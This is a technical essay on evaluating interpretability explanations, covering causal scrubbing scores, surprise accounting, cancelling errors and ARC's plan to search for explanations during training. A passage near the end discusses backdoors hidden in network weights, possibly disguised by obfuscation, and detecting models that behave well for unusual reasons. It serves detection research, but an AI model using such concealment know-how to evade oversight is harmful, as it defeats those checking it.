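In ARC's terms, causal scrubbing estimates the average loss, the argument π is the hypothesis, and the estimate is the average loss in scrubbed runs. The argument's surprise is its information gain, which here measures how far the hypothesis narrows the choice of path inputs. This scoring scheme is an informal proposal, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a trained network.

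The simplest version deals only with which paths matter. Suppose the treeified graph has T paths and the dataset D has |D| inputs. By default, the estimator gives every path a separate random input, so all |D|ᵀ combinations are equally likely. An argument divides the paths into blocks. The paths in one block, which may be empty, keep the original input, and the paths in each other block share one random input. With k resampled blocks, only |D|ᵏ combinations remain possible for a given original input, so the information gain is

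(T − k) log₂ |D|

With four paths and 256 inputs, each random choice that the argument removes costs 8 bits:

| Treatment of the four paths | Resampled blocks | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All resampled separately | 4 | 0 |
| Two kept, two resampled separately | 2 | 16 |
| Two kept, two resampled with a shared input | 1 | 24 |
| None kept, all four resampled with a shared input | 1 | 24 |
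| All kept | 0 | 32 |

The last row permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss and has the highest possible surprise score. In this respect it is like a brute-force proof, which is as surprising as the behaviour it explains.

The fourth row runs the whole network on one random input and compares the result with an unrelated label. This gives the shuffled loss, which is the 0% mark for loss recovered. The argument takes 24 bits because it still requires the four paths to have matching inputs. The zero-bit argument runs the network on four mismatched inputs, and its loss may be quite different. Zero bits and 0% loss recovered therefore correspond to different arguments.

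Redwood Research considered sampling every unimportant node separately but decided against it, partly because the researchers wanted the inputs to keep some of their usual correlations, though they weren't sure which ones mattered. With separate sampling, they would have had to add claims about which nodes to sample together to avoid a very high loss. That was inconvenient for them, but it suits surprise accounting, where an explanation should have to state such correlations and count them toward its total surprise.

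Their other reason, that the result would depend on how finely someone had divided the graph, is a more serious problem, because the bit count depends on this too. If we redraw one of the four paths as two parallel paths, keeping everything takes 40 bits instead of 32, although the network is the same. The graph acts as part of the reference class, and choosing it is as arbitrary as Hilton's choice of gates.

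### A price for claims about meaning

Most causal scrubbing hypotheses also claim what an activation represents. To price such a claim, we count the admissible combinations of path inputs, meaning those that the hypothesis permits for a given original input x. If A(x) is the set of these combinations and all of them are equally likely, the information gain is

T log₂ |D| − average of log₂ |A(x)|

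The rule for paths is the special case where A(x) always has |D|ᵏ members.

For example, in the network that checks for numbers greater than 3, nine digits enter the calculation, so by default there are 10⁹ combinations. The correct hypothesis restricts only two of the digits. If the label is TRUE, at least one of the two must exceed 3, which leaves 84 of the 100 pairs and gives a surprise of 0.25 bits. If the label is FALSE, neither may exceed 3, which leaves 16 pairs and gives a surprise of 2.64 bits. The weighted average is 0.63 bits.

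| Hypothesis | Information gain (bits per input) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 0 | 0% |
| Only the check on the first number matters | 0.97 | 29% |
| Both checks matter, and D combines them | 0.63 | 100% |
| The whole network gives the correct answer | 20.6 | 100% |
| No swaps permitted | 29.9 | 100% |

The surprise score distinguishes the last three hypotheses, which loss recovered cannot do. The claim that the whole network gives the correct answer scores 20.6 bits because it requires A, B and C to all read the same input. The detailed hypothesis lets them read different inputs, so its score is far lower even though it specifies much more. Its score is also lower than that of the incomplete hypothesis above it, which requires the first number to stay on the same side of 3 even when the second number already determines the answer.

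The formula needs a correction when features are correlated in the dataset. Suppose two features are each present in half of the inputs and agree in 90% of them. All four combinations occur, so counting admissible combinations gives 0 bits, leaving the label aside. But causal scrubbing preserves the 90% agreement, which has an information gain of 0.53 bits. The entropy formula gives the correct value because it uses the probability with which the algorithm draws each combination.

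Automatic circuit discovery depends on a claim about meaning made before the search begins. Someone chooses a single corrupted version of each prompt, so a connection can carry only one of two values. Suppose there are 256 prompts and, as in the ACDC test on GPT-2 Small, 32,000 connections. If we treat each connection as a separate path, reducing 256 choices to 2 adds 7 bits per connection, or 224,000 bits. Keeping the 68 connections that ACDC found adds only 68 more. Almost all of the total comes from the choice of corrupted prompts, which the usual count of connections leaves out.

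### Paying for an explanation on every input

To add the scrubbed loss to the explanation's surprise, we need the loss in bits. We can express it in bits when it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, as it is for most classifiers and language models. Such losses are usually in nats, which use natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. An error rate doesn't measure surprise, so we can't add the two columns of the last table.

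Even when expressed in bits, the loss measures surprise at the labels, while ARC's score for the circuit measured surprise at the outputs. A network that is often wrong has a high loss even if an explanation predicts all its mistakes. Redwood Research could have compared the full distribution of outputs instead, but preferred the average loss because comparing distributions would require explaining noise, even for a network with random weights that does nothing interesting. Chan and colleagues add that predicting every output correctly would still not show that an explanation's claims about the network's internals are right.

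A larger difference is that causal scrubbing averages both the surprise of the hypothesis and the loss over inputs, while Hilton's explanation of the circuit has a surprise that is counted only once. Applying causal scrubbing to Hilton's circuit shows the effect. Suppose the circuit's top half outputs TRUE on half of the 256 inputs. With no hypothesis, the two halves run on separate random inputs, so the final OR gate outputs TRUE 75% of the time and each output has 0.415 bits of surprise. The hypothesis that the halves always give opposite answers removes this surprise, but it also rules out half of the inputs for the bottom half, which adds 1 bit per input to the surprise of the hypothesis.

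Over all 256 inputs, the total is 256 bits with the hypothesis and 106.25 bits without one. Hilton's accounting gave the opposite result, with 23 bits for the full pattern and 107.25 for the final OR gate alone. Hilton counts the pattern of gates once, however many outputs it explains, because it is a fact about the circuit. The scrubbing score counts the agreement between the halves again on every input.

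This problem is general. A scrubbed network can predict the label only from information that the hypothesis lets through, and each bit of that information adds at least 1 bit to the hypothesis's bit count. So the bit count plus the loss is never lower than the entropy of the labels, which is also the average surprise from ignoring the inputs and always predicting each label with its overall frequency. In the digit example, the correct hypothesis has a bit count of 0.63, equal to the entropy of the labels. Even if the network were always right and completely certain, this hypothesis would only match that constant prediction.

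We could instead count the bits for writing down the hypothesis just once. There are 52 ways to divide four paths into blocks and choose which block to keep, if any, so 5.7 bits are enough to identify one of them. Spread over many inputs, this adds very little per input. But every hypothesis takes the same 5.7 bits under this code, including the one that keeps all four paths, so a hypothesis that explains nothing is no longer penalized.

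In 2022, Redwood Research was looking for a way to reward specific explanations and tentatively suggested a different use of entropy, which was to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce it. A limit avoids the problem with the sum because the entropy reduction is never added to the loss. In the example with digits, a limit of 1 bit per input would allow the correct hypothesis and exclude the two empty ones that also recover 100%. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and Redwood's researchers said they hadn't thought about the question much.

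### The parenthesis checker against a constant guess

The full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker does worse than a constant guess, even before we add the surprise of the hypothesis itself. Its loss is 1.22 nats (1.76 bits) per string, compared with 0.573 nats (0.83 bits) for the constant guess.

One author acknowledged that the write-up probably should have included this comparison, but still considered the result meaningful. The swaps preserve the usual variation in the network's activations, so the scrubbed network remains very confident, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The author expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess if its confidence were rescaled. Another researcher replied that no one else will care about results worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

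The scrubbed network's accuracy at least partly supports the author's expectation. The network classified 82% of strings correctly, and giving each of its answers an 82% probability of being right would produce an average loss of 0.47 nats, below 0.573. A finer correction that also used the network's confidence about each string could reduce the loss further.

This defence changes what the score measures. The corrected loss measures how much a well-calibrated observer could learn from the scrubbed network. The hypothesis was meant to explain why the original network has a loss of 0.0003 nats, and 1.22 is a poor estimate of that loss.

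### Sampling and deduction

Whether causal scrubbing counts as heuristic estimation depends on how strict the definition is. Christiano and colleagues use a broad definition, which they note includes even random sampling. Causal scrubbing fits this definition fairly well, and Chan and colleagues describe the method as a form of defeasible reasoning that evaluates particular considerations.

Causal scrubbing avoids one fault of sparse covariance propagation, which can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. Causal scrubbing averages values that the output node has computed, so if that node computes a square, the estimate can't be negative. For the earlier example of (X − 2Y + Z)², resampling the three quantities separately gives an estimate of 6, which is a possible value but far from the sensible guess of 0.42.

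An estimator must also be able to combine arguments. This is easy for arguments about paths, because we can permit only the swaps that both arguments permit. With four paths and 256 inputs, one argument might leave the first two paths unswapped, which uses 16 bits, and another might make the last two share an input, which uses 8. The combined argument uses 24 bits. But researchers may redraw the graph differently for different hypotheses, and Redwood Research knows of no general way to combine hypotheses with incompatible graphs.

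ARC wants a *deductive* estimator, which the broad definition doesn't require. Such an estimator doesn't generalise from observed outputs as sampling does. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms. If someone computes 1,000 randomly chosen terms and each is 7, sampling gives an estimate of about 7 × 2²⁵⁶ for the sum. A deductive estimator corrects only its estimates of those 1,000 terms. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues again described their subject as deductive reasoning about mathematical quantities.

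The two would still differ without randomness. A sampler could use a fixed formula to choose inputs that look random, and we would learn no more from its estimate about why the network behaves as it does. Causal scrubbing could also replace its random draws with a complete list of the permitted combinations. With four paths and 256 inputs, that means about 4.3 billion runs even for a single label. This would remove the sampling error, but it would be closer to a brute-force proof than to the short deduction that ARC wants.

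Another of their comparisons is more favourable to causal scrubbing. Deliberately scrambling a circuit's workings without changing its outputs leaves the estimate from ordinary sampling unchanged, but a short proof about the circuit would require unscrambling it. Like the proof, a detailed scrubbing hypothesis depends on the circuit's internal structure, because it has to identify which activations carry which features. If nobody can find those activations, the only hypotheses left treat the whole circuit as a single node, and these have high surprise scores.

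Causal scrubbing therefore falls between the two. The hypothesis describes structure, and the presumption of independence applies at specific places inside the network. But the algorithm estimates what follows from these assumptions by running the network, so it can show that inputs with the same answer are interchangeable at A, but not how A detects a number greater than 3. Like sampling, it also handles rare events poorly, and estimating their probabilities is one of the main uses ARC has in mind for heuristic arguments.

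## How false hypotheses earn good scores

Causal scrubbing estimates how well a network would perform if its activations were related only in the ways a hypothesis allows. A wrong hypothesis usually omits relations that help the network, so the scrubbed network performs worse. But some relations hurt performance, and omitting those improves it. If this improvement is as large as the loss from the hypothesis's other mistakes, the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

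A hypothesis can gain by ignoring a covariance. Suppose the loss is ab, where a and b each average 1 and have a covariance of 0.5. By the exact rule for products, the true average loss is 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ignoring the covariance gives an estimate of 1, which makes the network look better than it is.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Small artificial graphs are useful for testing causal scrubbing because researchers know exactly how the graphs work. In one test, a graph added four random digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses each claimed a different order. The true order had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did the order that swapped the first two digits. Loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong, and shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

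That graph never makes a mistake, so a swap that changes its answer can only increase the loss. When a graph does make mistakes, a swap can also correct one. In another test, the input was three random digits and a fourth element that was either −1 or +1. The right answer was the sum of all four, but the graph always added 2 too much, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the fourth element doesn't matter:

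| Original fourth element | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2. Since shuffled labels gave an error of 6.0, the hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss. If the errors had been squared, the average would have risen from 4 to 6, but the hypothesis would still have recovered about 96% of the loss.

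A third graph read two random bits and always output the first, although the right answer was whether the bits differed. It was right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, the scrubbed graph was also right half the time. The percentage of loss recovered is undefined here, because shuffled labels also give the same error rate and the formula becomes 0/0.

Whole graphs, like individual features, can be mistaken for each other when they always agree in the dataset. For example, a graph that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁ gives the same answers as one that checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁ if the inputs are digits from 1 to 9, but different answers if one number is positive and the other negative.

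### Components that suppress a heuristic

Networks often rely on a rule of thumb that works only some of the time, and they may have other components that counteract it. Redwood Research gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where the task is to name the person who receives an object. Some attention heads raise the score of the recipient's name, and "negative name mover" heads lower it. On prompts where the rule of thumb is right, the negative heads only make the prediction worse. If a hypothesis leaves these heads out, scrubbing gives them activations from another prompt, so they tend to suppress some other name.

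Suppose the main heads add 3 to the right name's score, a second group of heads adds 1, and the suppressing heads subtract 1. The full network gives the name a score of 3. A hypothesis that includes only the main heads also gives 3, so it seems complete even though it misses two groups of heads.

A stricter test, called completeness, removes the same part from both the network and the proposed circuit, then checks whether they still agree. If the suppressing heads act only when the main heads do, removing the main heads leaves a score of 1 in the network and 0 in the circuit, which exposes the omission. But if the suppressing heads act regardless, both scores are 0 and the incomplete hypothesis passes again.

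### Noise that shrinks when sampled separately

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, but the features then interfere with one another, which adds noise to its calculations. Suppose noise e, with average 0 and variance 1, reaches the output by two paths. The output is then off by 2e, so the mean squared error is 4. If a hypothesis treats the paths as unrelated, scrubbing draws the noise separately for each, and the mean squared error falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

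This can hide a real mistake. Suppose the network also uses a feature with variance 1, and the hypothesis wrongly claims that it doesn't matter. Replacing the feature with an independent value adds 2 to the error, which brings the total back to 4. The hypothesis then recovers 100% of the loss even though it contains two mistakes. Redwood Research reports that separate sampling had this effect in an experiment on its parenthesis checker.

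A hypothesis can avoid this problem without explaining the noise, because resampling the noise as a single term preserves the error of 4. Redwood's convention of sampling a node's unimportant inputs together therefore helps, but it doesn't cover noise that enters through different nodes.

### Information supplied by the hypothesis

Scrubbing uses the hypothesis to choose replacement inputs, so a hypothesis that contains the right answers can pass them to the network. Redwood's researchers illustrate this with a game in which a network receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, which looks random to anyone who can't compute it. Half the rounds are EASY and half are HARD, with these payoffs:

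| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes. Guessing scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in EASY rounds and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 in HARD ones. Its best strategy is to guess in EASY rounds and answer "I don't know" in HARD ones, for an average score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the network gives its usual guess in EASY rounds and the correct answer in HARD ones. Scrubbing may then replace an input with any other for which the hypothesis predicts the same output:

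- **HARD rounds.** Suppose the correct answer is 1. Half the possible replacements are HARD inputs, on which the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1, which is correct here and scores 10. The average is 5.
- **EASY rounds.** Half the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, worth 0.5 on average. The other half are HARD inputs, on which the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The average is 0.25.

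The scrubbed score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the true score. Someone who wanted the two scores to match would reject the hypothesis, but a search for high scores would select it. In a larger hypothesis, the surplus could hide other mistakes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem in causal abstraction. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps, though the theory doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the recipient-naming task with language models whose weights were still random. Those models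 couldn't do the task, so the algorithm's structure must have come from the map.

### Whether charging for the explanation helps

We can apply the information-gain penalty to all four mechanisms. If the dataset has 256 inputs, keeping a path's original input or making two paths share an input adds 8 bits. In the sum example, only the fourth element's value matters, and keeping it adds 1 bit. In the hash game, the true hypothesis predicts "I don't know" half the time and each of the two guesses a quarter of the time, which adds 1.5 bits. The false hypothesis predicts each of two answers half the time, which adds 1 bit.

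| What the true account adds | Extra bits per input | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth element matters | 1 | Unchanged |
| The suppressing heads and the second group, one path each | 16 | Unchanged |
| The two noise terms are the same | 8 | Worse |
| The network answers "I don't know" in HARD rounds | 0.5 | Worse |

In every case, the true hypothesis takes more bits to describe and performs no better, so counting the explanation's bits favors the false one. A penalty for length only helps against hypotheses that include too much, and three of these four leave something out.

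Two changes to the score would catch some of the errors. One is to penalize the distance between the scrubbed and true performance instead of rewarding high performance. This would count against the hash hypothesis, which scores 2.625 instead of 0.25, but it would miss errors that cancel exactly. The other is to penalize computation, which would also count against the hash hypothesis because it has to compute hashes and the network never does. A penalty for complicated alignment maps might work similarly, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed. However, they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

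### Cherry-picked arguments

Heuristic estimators have the same weakness. In the example of 1,000 coin tosses worth +1 or −1, revealing only tosses that came up +1 raises the estimated total even if the true total is 0. Similarly, a hypothesis that includes the main attention heads but leaves out the suppressing ones is misleading even though everything it includes is real.

More arguments don't always correct the error. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an infinite sum whose terms are +1/xˢ or −1/xˢ at random, for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with s between 1/2 and 1. The sum is almost certainly finite, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do its negative ones. However many terms an estimate already includes, someone can choose others that move it as far up or down as they like. Proving limits on the answer doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues construct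 a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, and show that selected terms can swing its estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

We can detect this kind of selection with surprise accounting if we know the true value. If 500 of the 1,000 tosses came up +1, revealing them all takes 500 bits. For the total to be 0, the other 500 tosses must then all be −1, which adds another 500 bits of surprise. With no explanation, a total of 0 has only about 5 bits of surprise. But estimators are most useful when nobody knows the true value, and then we can't calculate the second part of the score.

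In 2024, Christiano and colleagues accepted that surprise accounting would not prevent cherry-picked arguments from biasing an estimator. They expected it to help people find good arguments, because it favours a short argument that explains a quantity over one that computes it term by term. They left open whether the estimator should have to detect cherry-picked arguments.

### An adversary who adds detail

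Redwood Research proposed testing a hypothesis by letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the scrubbed performance most, an idea its researchers credit mostly to ARC. If the hypothesis already covers everything important, no addition should make much difference. The researchers suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, so they are aiming for something weaker.

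Redwood calls the combination of the two hypotheses, which permits only the swaps that both permit, a *join*. It works well on three of the examples:

- **Suppressing heads.** The adversary adds them, and the right name's score falls from 3 to 2. The proposer then has to add the second group of heads to bring it back to 3.
- **Noise.** The adversary requires both paths to use the same input, which adds 2 to the error.
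- **The hash game.** The adversary requires replacements to have the same mode. HARD inputs can no longer borrow guesses from EASY ones, and the score falls from 2.625 to 0.25.

It fails on the sum with the fourth element. If the adversary adds that element to the hypothesis, the average error is still 2. Dividing the inputs into smaller groups doesn't change this, because within any group a swap from −1 to +1 is exactly as likely as the reverse.

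A more general obstacle is that the proposer and the adversary may redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways. For example, the proposer might split an activation h into a predicted value p and the error h − p, and claim that the error doesn't matter. The adversary might split the same activation into q and h − q. Both graphs compute the same function, but h − p is not a node in the adversary's graph, so the adversary's hypothesis doesn't specify whether swapping it is allowed. Researchers can't forbid redrawing, because many hypotheses depend on it. Redwood's researchers noted in 2022 that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

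ARC's version of the problem is how to merge arguments that presume independence in different places. Christiano and colleagues studied it using the permanent of a matrix, which for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Presuming independence between rows gives an estimate of 10.5, and presuming it between columns gives 12. One way to merge these estimates is to multiply them and divide by 12.5, a cruder estimate based on the average of all four entries, which gives 10.08. This rule never gives a negative estimate for a matrix without negative entries, but it doesn't meet their definition of accuracy. A merge based on linear regression meets that definition, but can give a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive. They were still looking for a rule without such faults.

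### Debate

Instead of a single challenge, two sides could take turns presenting arguments, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. Christiano and colleagues showed that this can also give the wrong answer. Suppose there are 3,000 numbers, 1,000 of them +2 and 2,000 of them −1, which total 0. Each side reveals one number per turn. After 1,000 turns each, the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. It returns to 0 only after the low side reveals the other 1,000 numbers.

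The high side has an advantage because each of its arguments moves the estimate twice as far as one from the low side. In an infinite sum with suitably shrinking terms, the high side never runs out of positive terms, and the estimate grows without limit even though the true sum is finite.

To be robust against this, an estimator would need to account for how someone selected the arguments as well as what they show. For example, if an advocate is trying to raise an estimate as far as possible, the absence of a stronger argument is itself evidence. Christiano and colleagues think these failures affect only badly behaved quantities. They say the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in doubt if the failures also affected ordinary ones.

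### Worst cases instead of averages

Averaging lets gains and losses cancel, so an obvious remedy is to examine each input separately. In the example with the sum, the loss on each input rises or falls by an average of 1, although the average loss doesn't change. Redwood's researchers later began to look at individual inputs as well. A stricter test would be to find the most damaging swap the hypothesis permits. In the same example, this swap replaces −1 with +1 and doubles the error to 4.

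uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, applied the idea to three published circuits. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which made a million pairs for each circuit, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full network and the circuit.

| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
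| Name the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for naming the recipient did worst on prompts about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active on these prompts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might cause further failures. The date-range circuit's most likely answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases.

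Their test was harsher than the original ones, because a corrupted prompt could differ from the ordinary one in object and place as well as names. This probably contributed to the high averages.

A worst-case score has weaknesses too. If an explanation correctly treats some variation as noise, the most damaging swap will select the most extreme noise and make the explanation look bad. The maximum also gives little idea of how wrong a hypothesis is overall. Finally, a strict worst-case standard treats unexplained parts the way a proof does, which brings back the difficulty that led ARC to give up on proofs.

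### The dispute over what loss recovered means

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months after its publication that he most regretted having thought the scores were easy to interpret. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, he asked whether a score such as 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors, and said he didn't know. A score of 95% would have made it plausible that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores could have come from explanations good enough for AI safety work or from ones too incomplete to be useful.

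Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what they help people do, such as construct inputs that make the network fail or tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Researchers could still use the scrubbing score to find explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them by how useful they are.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but had given up on the goal behind it. Redwood had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores. Shlegeris believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and doubted that anyone would. Shlegeris thought others had made little use of causal scrubbing partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad.

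A colleague agreed about the bad scores but noted that researchers had applied the method to many very small networks, including to confirm solutions to public interpretability challenges. Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to circuits that nobody has labelled, such as those ACDC finds, if they are useful for some further task. Another commenter replied that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand, and that the answer for unlabelled circuits probably depends on the network's design and how small the circuit has to be. An earlier commenter had worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether a circuit is genuine.

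Judging an explanation by its use avoids the question of what 50% means, and a hypothesis that passes because of cancellation is unlikely to help predict failures. But success at one task doesn't show that an explanation is complete. The hypothesis that omits the suppressing heads could be good enough for many purposes and still fail on inputs where those heads matter, which is a particular concern for anomaly detection.

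Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits in their sparse models were not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's two kinds of swap, used alone, was much harder for the circuits to withstand than mean ablation. They argued that using mean ablation instead didn't sacrifice too much faithfulness, and hoped that later work would meet the full standard.

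### How reliable the scores are

Published circuits have also had mixed results in statistical tests. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned the informal requirements for a circuit into testable hypotheses. The circuit for Python function descriptions passed the minimality test, which checks for unnecessary connections. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they matched the network.

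A comparison with random circuits is an easier test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranks above all 100. The circuits are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but an incomplete circuit could rank just as high.

Scores can also vary with the choice of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures how much the circuit changes when the sample changes. One measure is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits with 100 connections each, 80 of them shared, have an overlap of 80/120, or about 67%. The paper also measures how much the circuit depends on the experimenter's choices, such as how to corrupt the inputs.

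*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can differ because of the test inputs alone. The median estimate was 5.6 percentage points, more than the 4 points that separated Redwood's hypothesis about heads 1.0 and 2.0 from the claim that these heads don't use head 0.0's output. The two experiments used different measures and models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how meaningful a 4-point gap is.

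In one case the difference was about 122 points. There, an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero, as in the example with two random bits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) raises the same suspicion about individual prompts, on which a circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly. Its experiments suggest that these low scores typically don't mean the circuit lacks an important connection.

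## Using the score to search for explanations

In the work described so far, people wrote the hypotheses and a score judged them. ARC also wants the score to guide a computer in finding explanations that are too long for anyone to read. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center outlined a search in three steps:

1. Write a generic explanation with free parameters.
2. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent to lower the total surprise, in parallel with the network's own training.
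3. Use the result to check that the network has a desired property, or to detect when it behaves well for an unusual reason.

Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it, and repeats. The plan left most details open, and later that year ARC still described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing.

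### Gradient descent on the logic circuit

In Hilton's circuit, the free parameters are the claims that each pair of wires or gates is "same" or "different". Gradient descent needs parameters that can change gradually, so suppose an explanation can hold each pattern with more or less confidence. With no confidence, it gives every pair a 50% chance of fitting the pattern, which is the default. With half confidence it gives 75%, an information gain of 0.19 bits per pair, and with full confidence 100%, a gain of 1 bit. If the explanation already includes the final OR gate, the totals are:

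| Confidence in the pattern of NOTs | Confidence in the pattern of gates | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 107.25 |
| Half | None | 109.12 |
| None | Half | 108.57 |
| Half | Half | 100.21 |
| Full | Full | 23 |

A little confidence in either pattern alone raises the total, so a search that adjusted one at a time in small steps would stop where it started. Full confidence in the pattern of NOTs alone lowers the total by 0.08 bits, but the search would have to pass through higher totals to get there. Raising confidence in both together lowers the total from the start. But the slope is exactly zero in the first row, so gradient descent would have to begin with a little confidence in both patterns.

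This example makes the search look easier than it is, because someone has already thought of the two patterns and both are true. For a real network, the generic explanation would need enough parameters to express patterns that nobody has thought of.

### Why the search should run during training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In principle, someone could disguise a backdoor so well that studying the finished weights would not reveal it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post that gives one researcher's view of ARC's plan, notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, a search that started after training would fail, but a search that runs during training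 can record each piece of structure as it appears.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses logic formulas to illustrate a more general reason. Each formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause contains three variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of these is true. If we set the variables at random, a clause is true with probability 7/8. If we also treat the clauses as independent, a formula with 100 clauses is true with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

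For randomly chosen formulas, this is exactly the right average. But if someone puts x₁ in every clause to make the formula true often, it will be true at least half the time. The person who chose the formula had the information needed for a good estimate, and someone watching them choose could have learned it too. ARC therefore hopes to begin with an estimate that treats the network as random and update it whenever training adds structure.

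This requires access to training from the beginning. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, pointed out that a developer might only be refining a base model it had trained years earlier. As Matolcsi understood it, this could make the plan unworkable unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch.

### Searching over models of activations

An activation model is a probability distribution over a network's activations, with parameters that a search can adjust. ARC describes two kinds, both of which work through the network one layer at a time.

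The first kind treats the activations in each layer as jointly normal. Its parameters are the average of each activation and the variances and covariances of the activations. A layer with 1,000 activations has 1,000 averages and 500,500 variances and covariances. The method applies covariance propagation to whole layers. It calculates the averages and covariances that the network's arithmetic would produce in the next layer, then uses the normal distribution that matches them.

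The second kind describes a layer as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction and a distribution for how strongly it is active, and the features vary independently. Sparse autoencoders are similar, but they are trained on sampled activations, so they can't learn a feature that never appears in the sample. ARC's version calculates each layer's features from those of the layer before, so in principle it can include features that are active only on very rare inputs.

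We can score an activation model in two parts. The first is the information gain over a default in which all activations in a layer are independent, summed over the layers. The second is the surprise of the network's actual outputs under the distribution the model predicts for the last layer.

For example, suppose two activations each have average 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the network raises an alarm when their sum exceeds 3. If the explanation leaves out the correlation, it predicts an alarm on 1.7% of inputs. Including the correlation raises this to the correct rate, 6.2%. The information gain is 1.2 bits, and the surprise of the outputs falls by 0.05 bits per input. If we count the gain once, tracking the correlation is worthwhile when there are at least 23 inputs. If we count the gain for every input, tracking the correlation is never worthwhile and a search would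 return the empty explanation, a problem that causal scrubbing also had.

### A network that checks its own hash

Modelling one layer at a time loses track of how the network computed its activations. ARC's example uses a function h that returns 0 or 1 and looks random to anyone who can't analyse it. The first layer takes an input x and passes on x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values of h(x) match.

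The values always match, so the network always outputs 1. But a simple activation model can't represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the stored value as an unrelated coin toss. It makes the same approximation at the second layer, with a second coin toss. Two independent coin tosses match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. Over 256 inputs, this leaves 256 bits of surprise.

Each approximation is reasonable, but their errors are related because both layers compute the same function. ARC fixes this by modeling all the layers together and noticing that they share h(x). The explanation can then use one coin for both layers, which gives the right answer without explaining how h works.

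Modelling every layer together creates a different problem. Suppose a network checks whether its own activations are consistent with each other, and real activations always pass. If the activation model gives some probability to combinations that no input could produce, it will predict that the check sometimes fails.

Allowing only consistent combinations is too strict, however. Suppose a function with a million possible inputs either always returns 0 or returns 1 on exactly one input, with equal probability, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is one in two million. A consistent activation model can't give this estimate, because any probability it gives to the output 1 has to come from an actual input that produces 1, and nobody can efficiently find such an input even if it exists.

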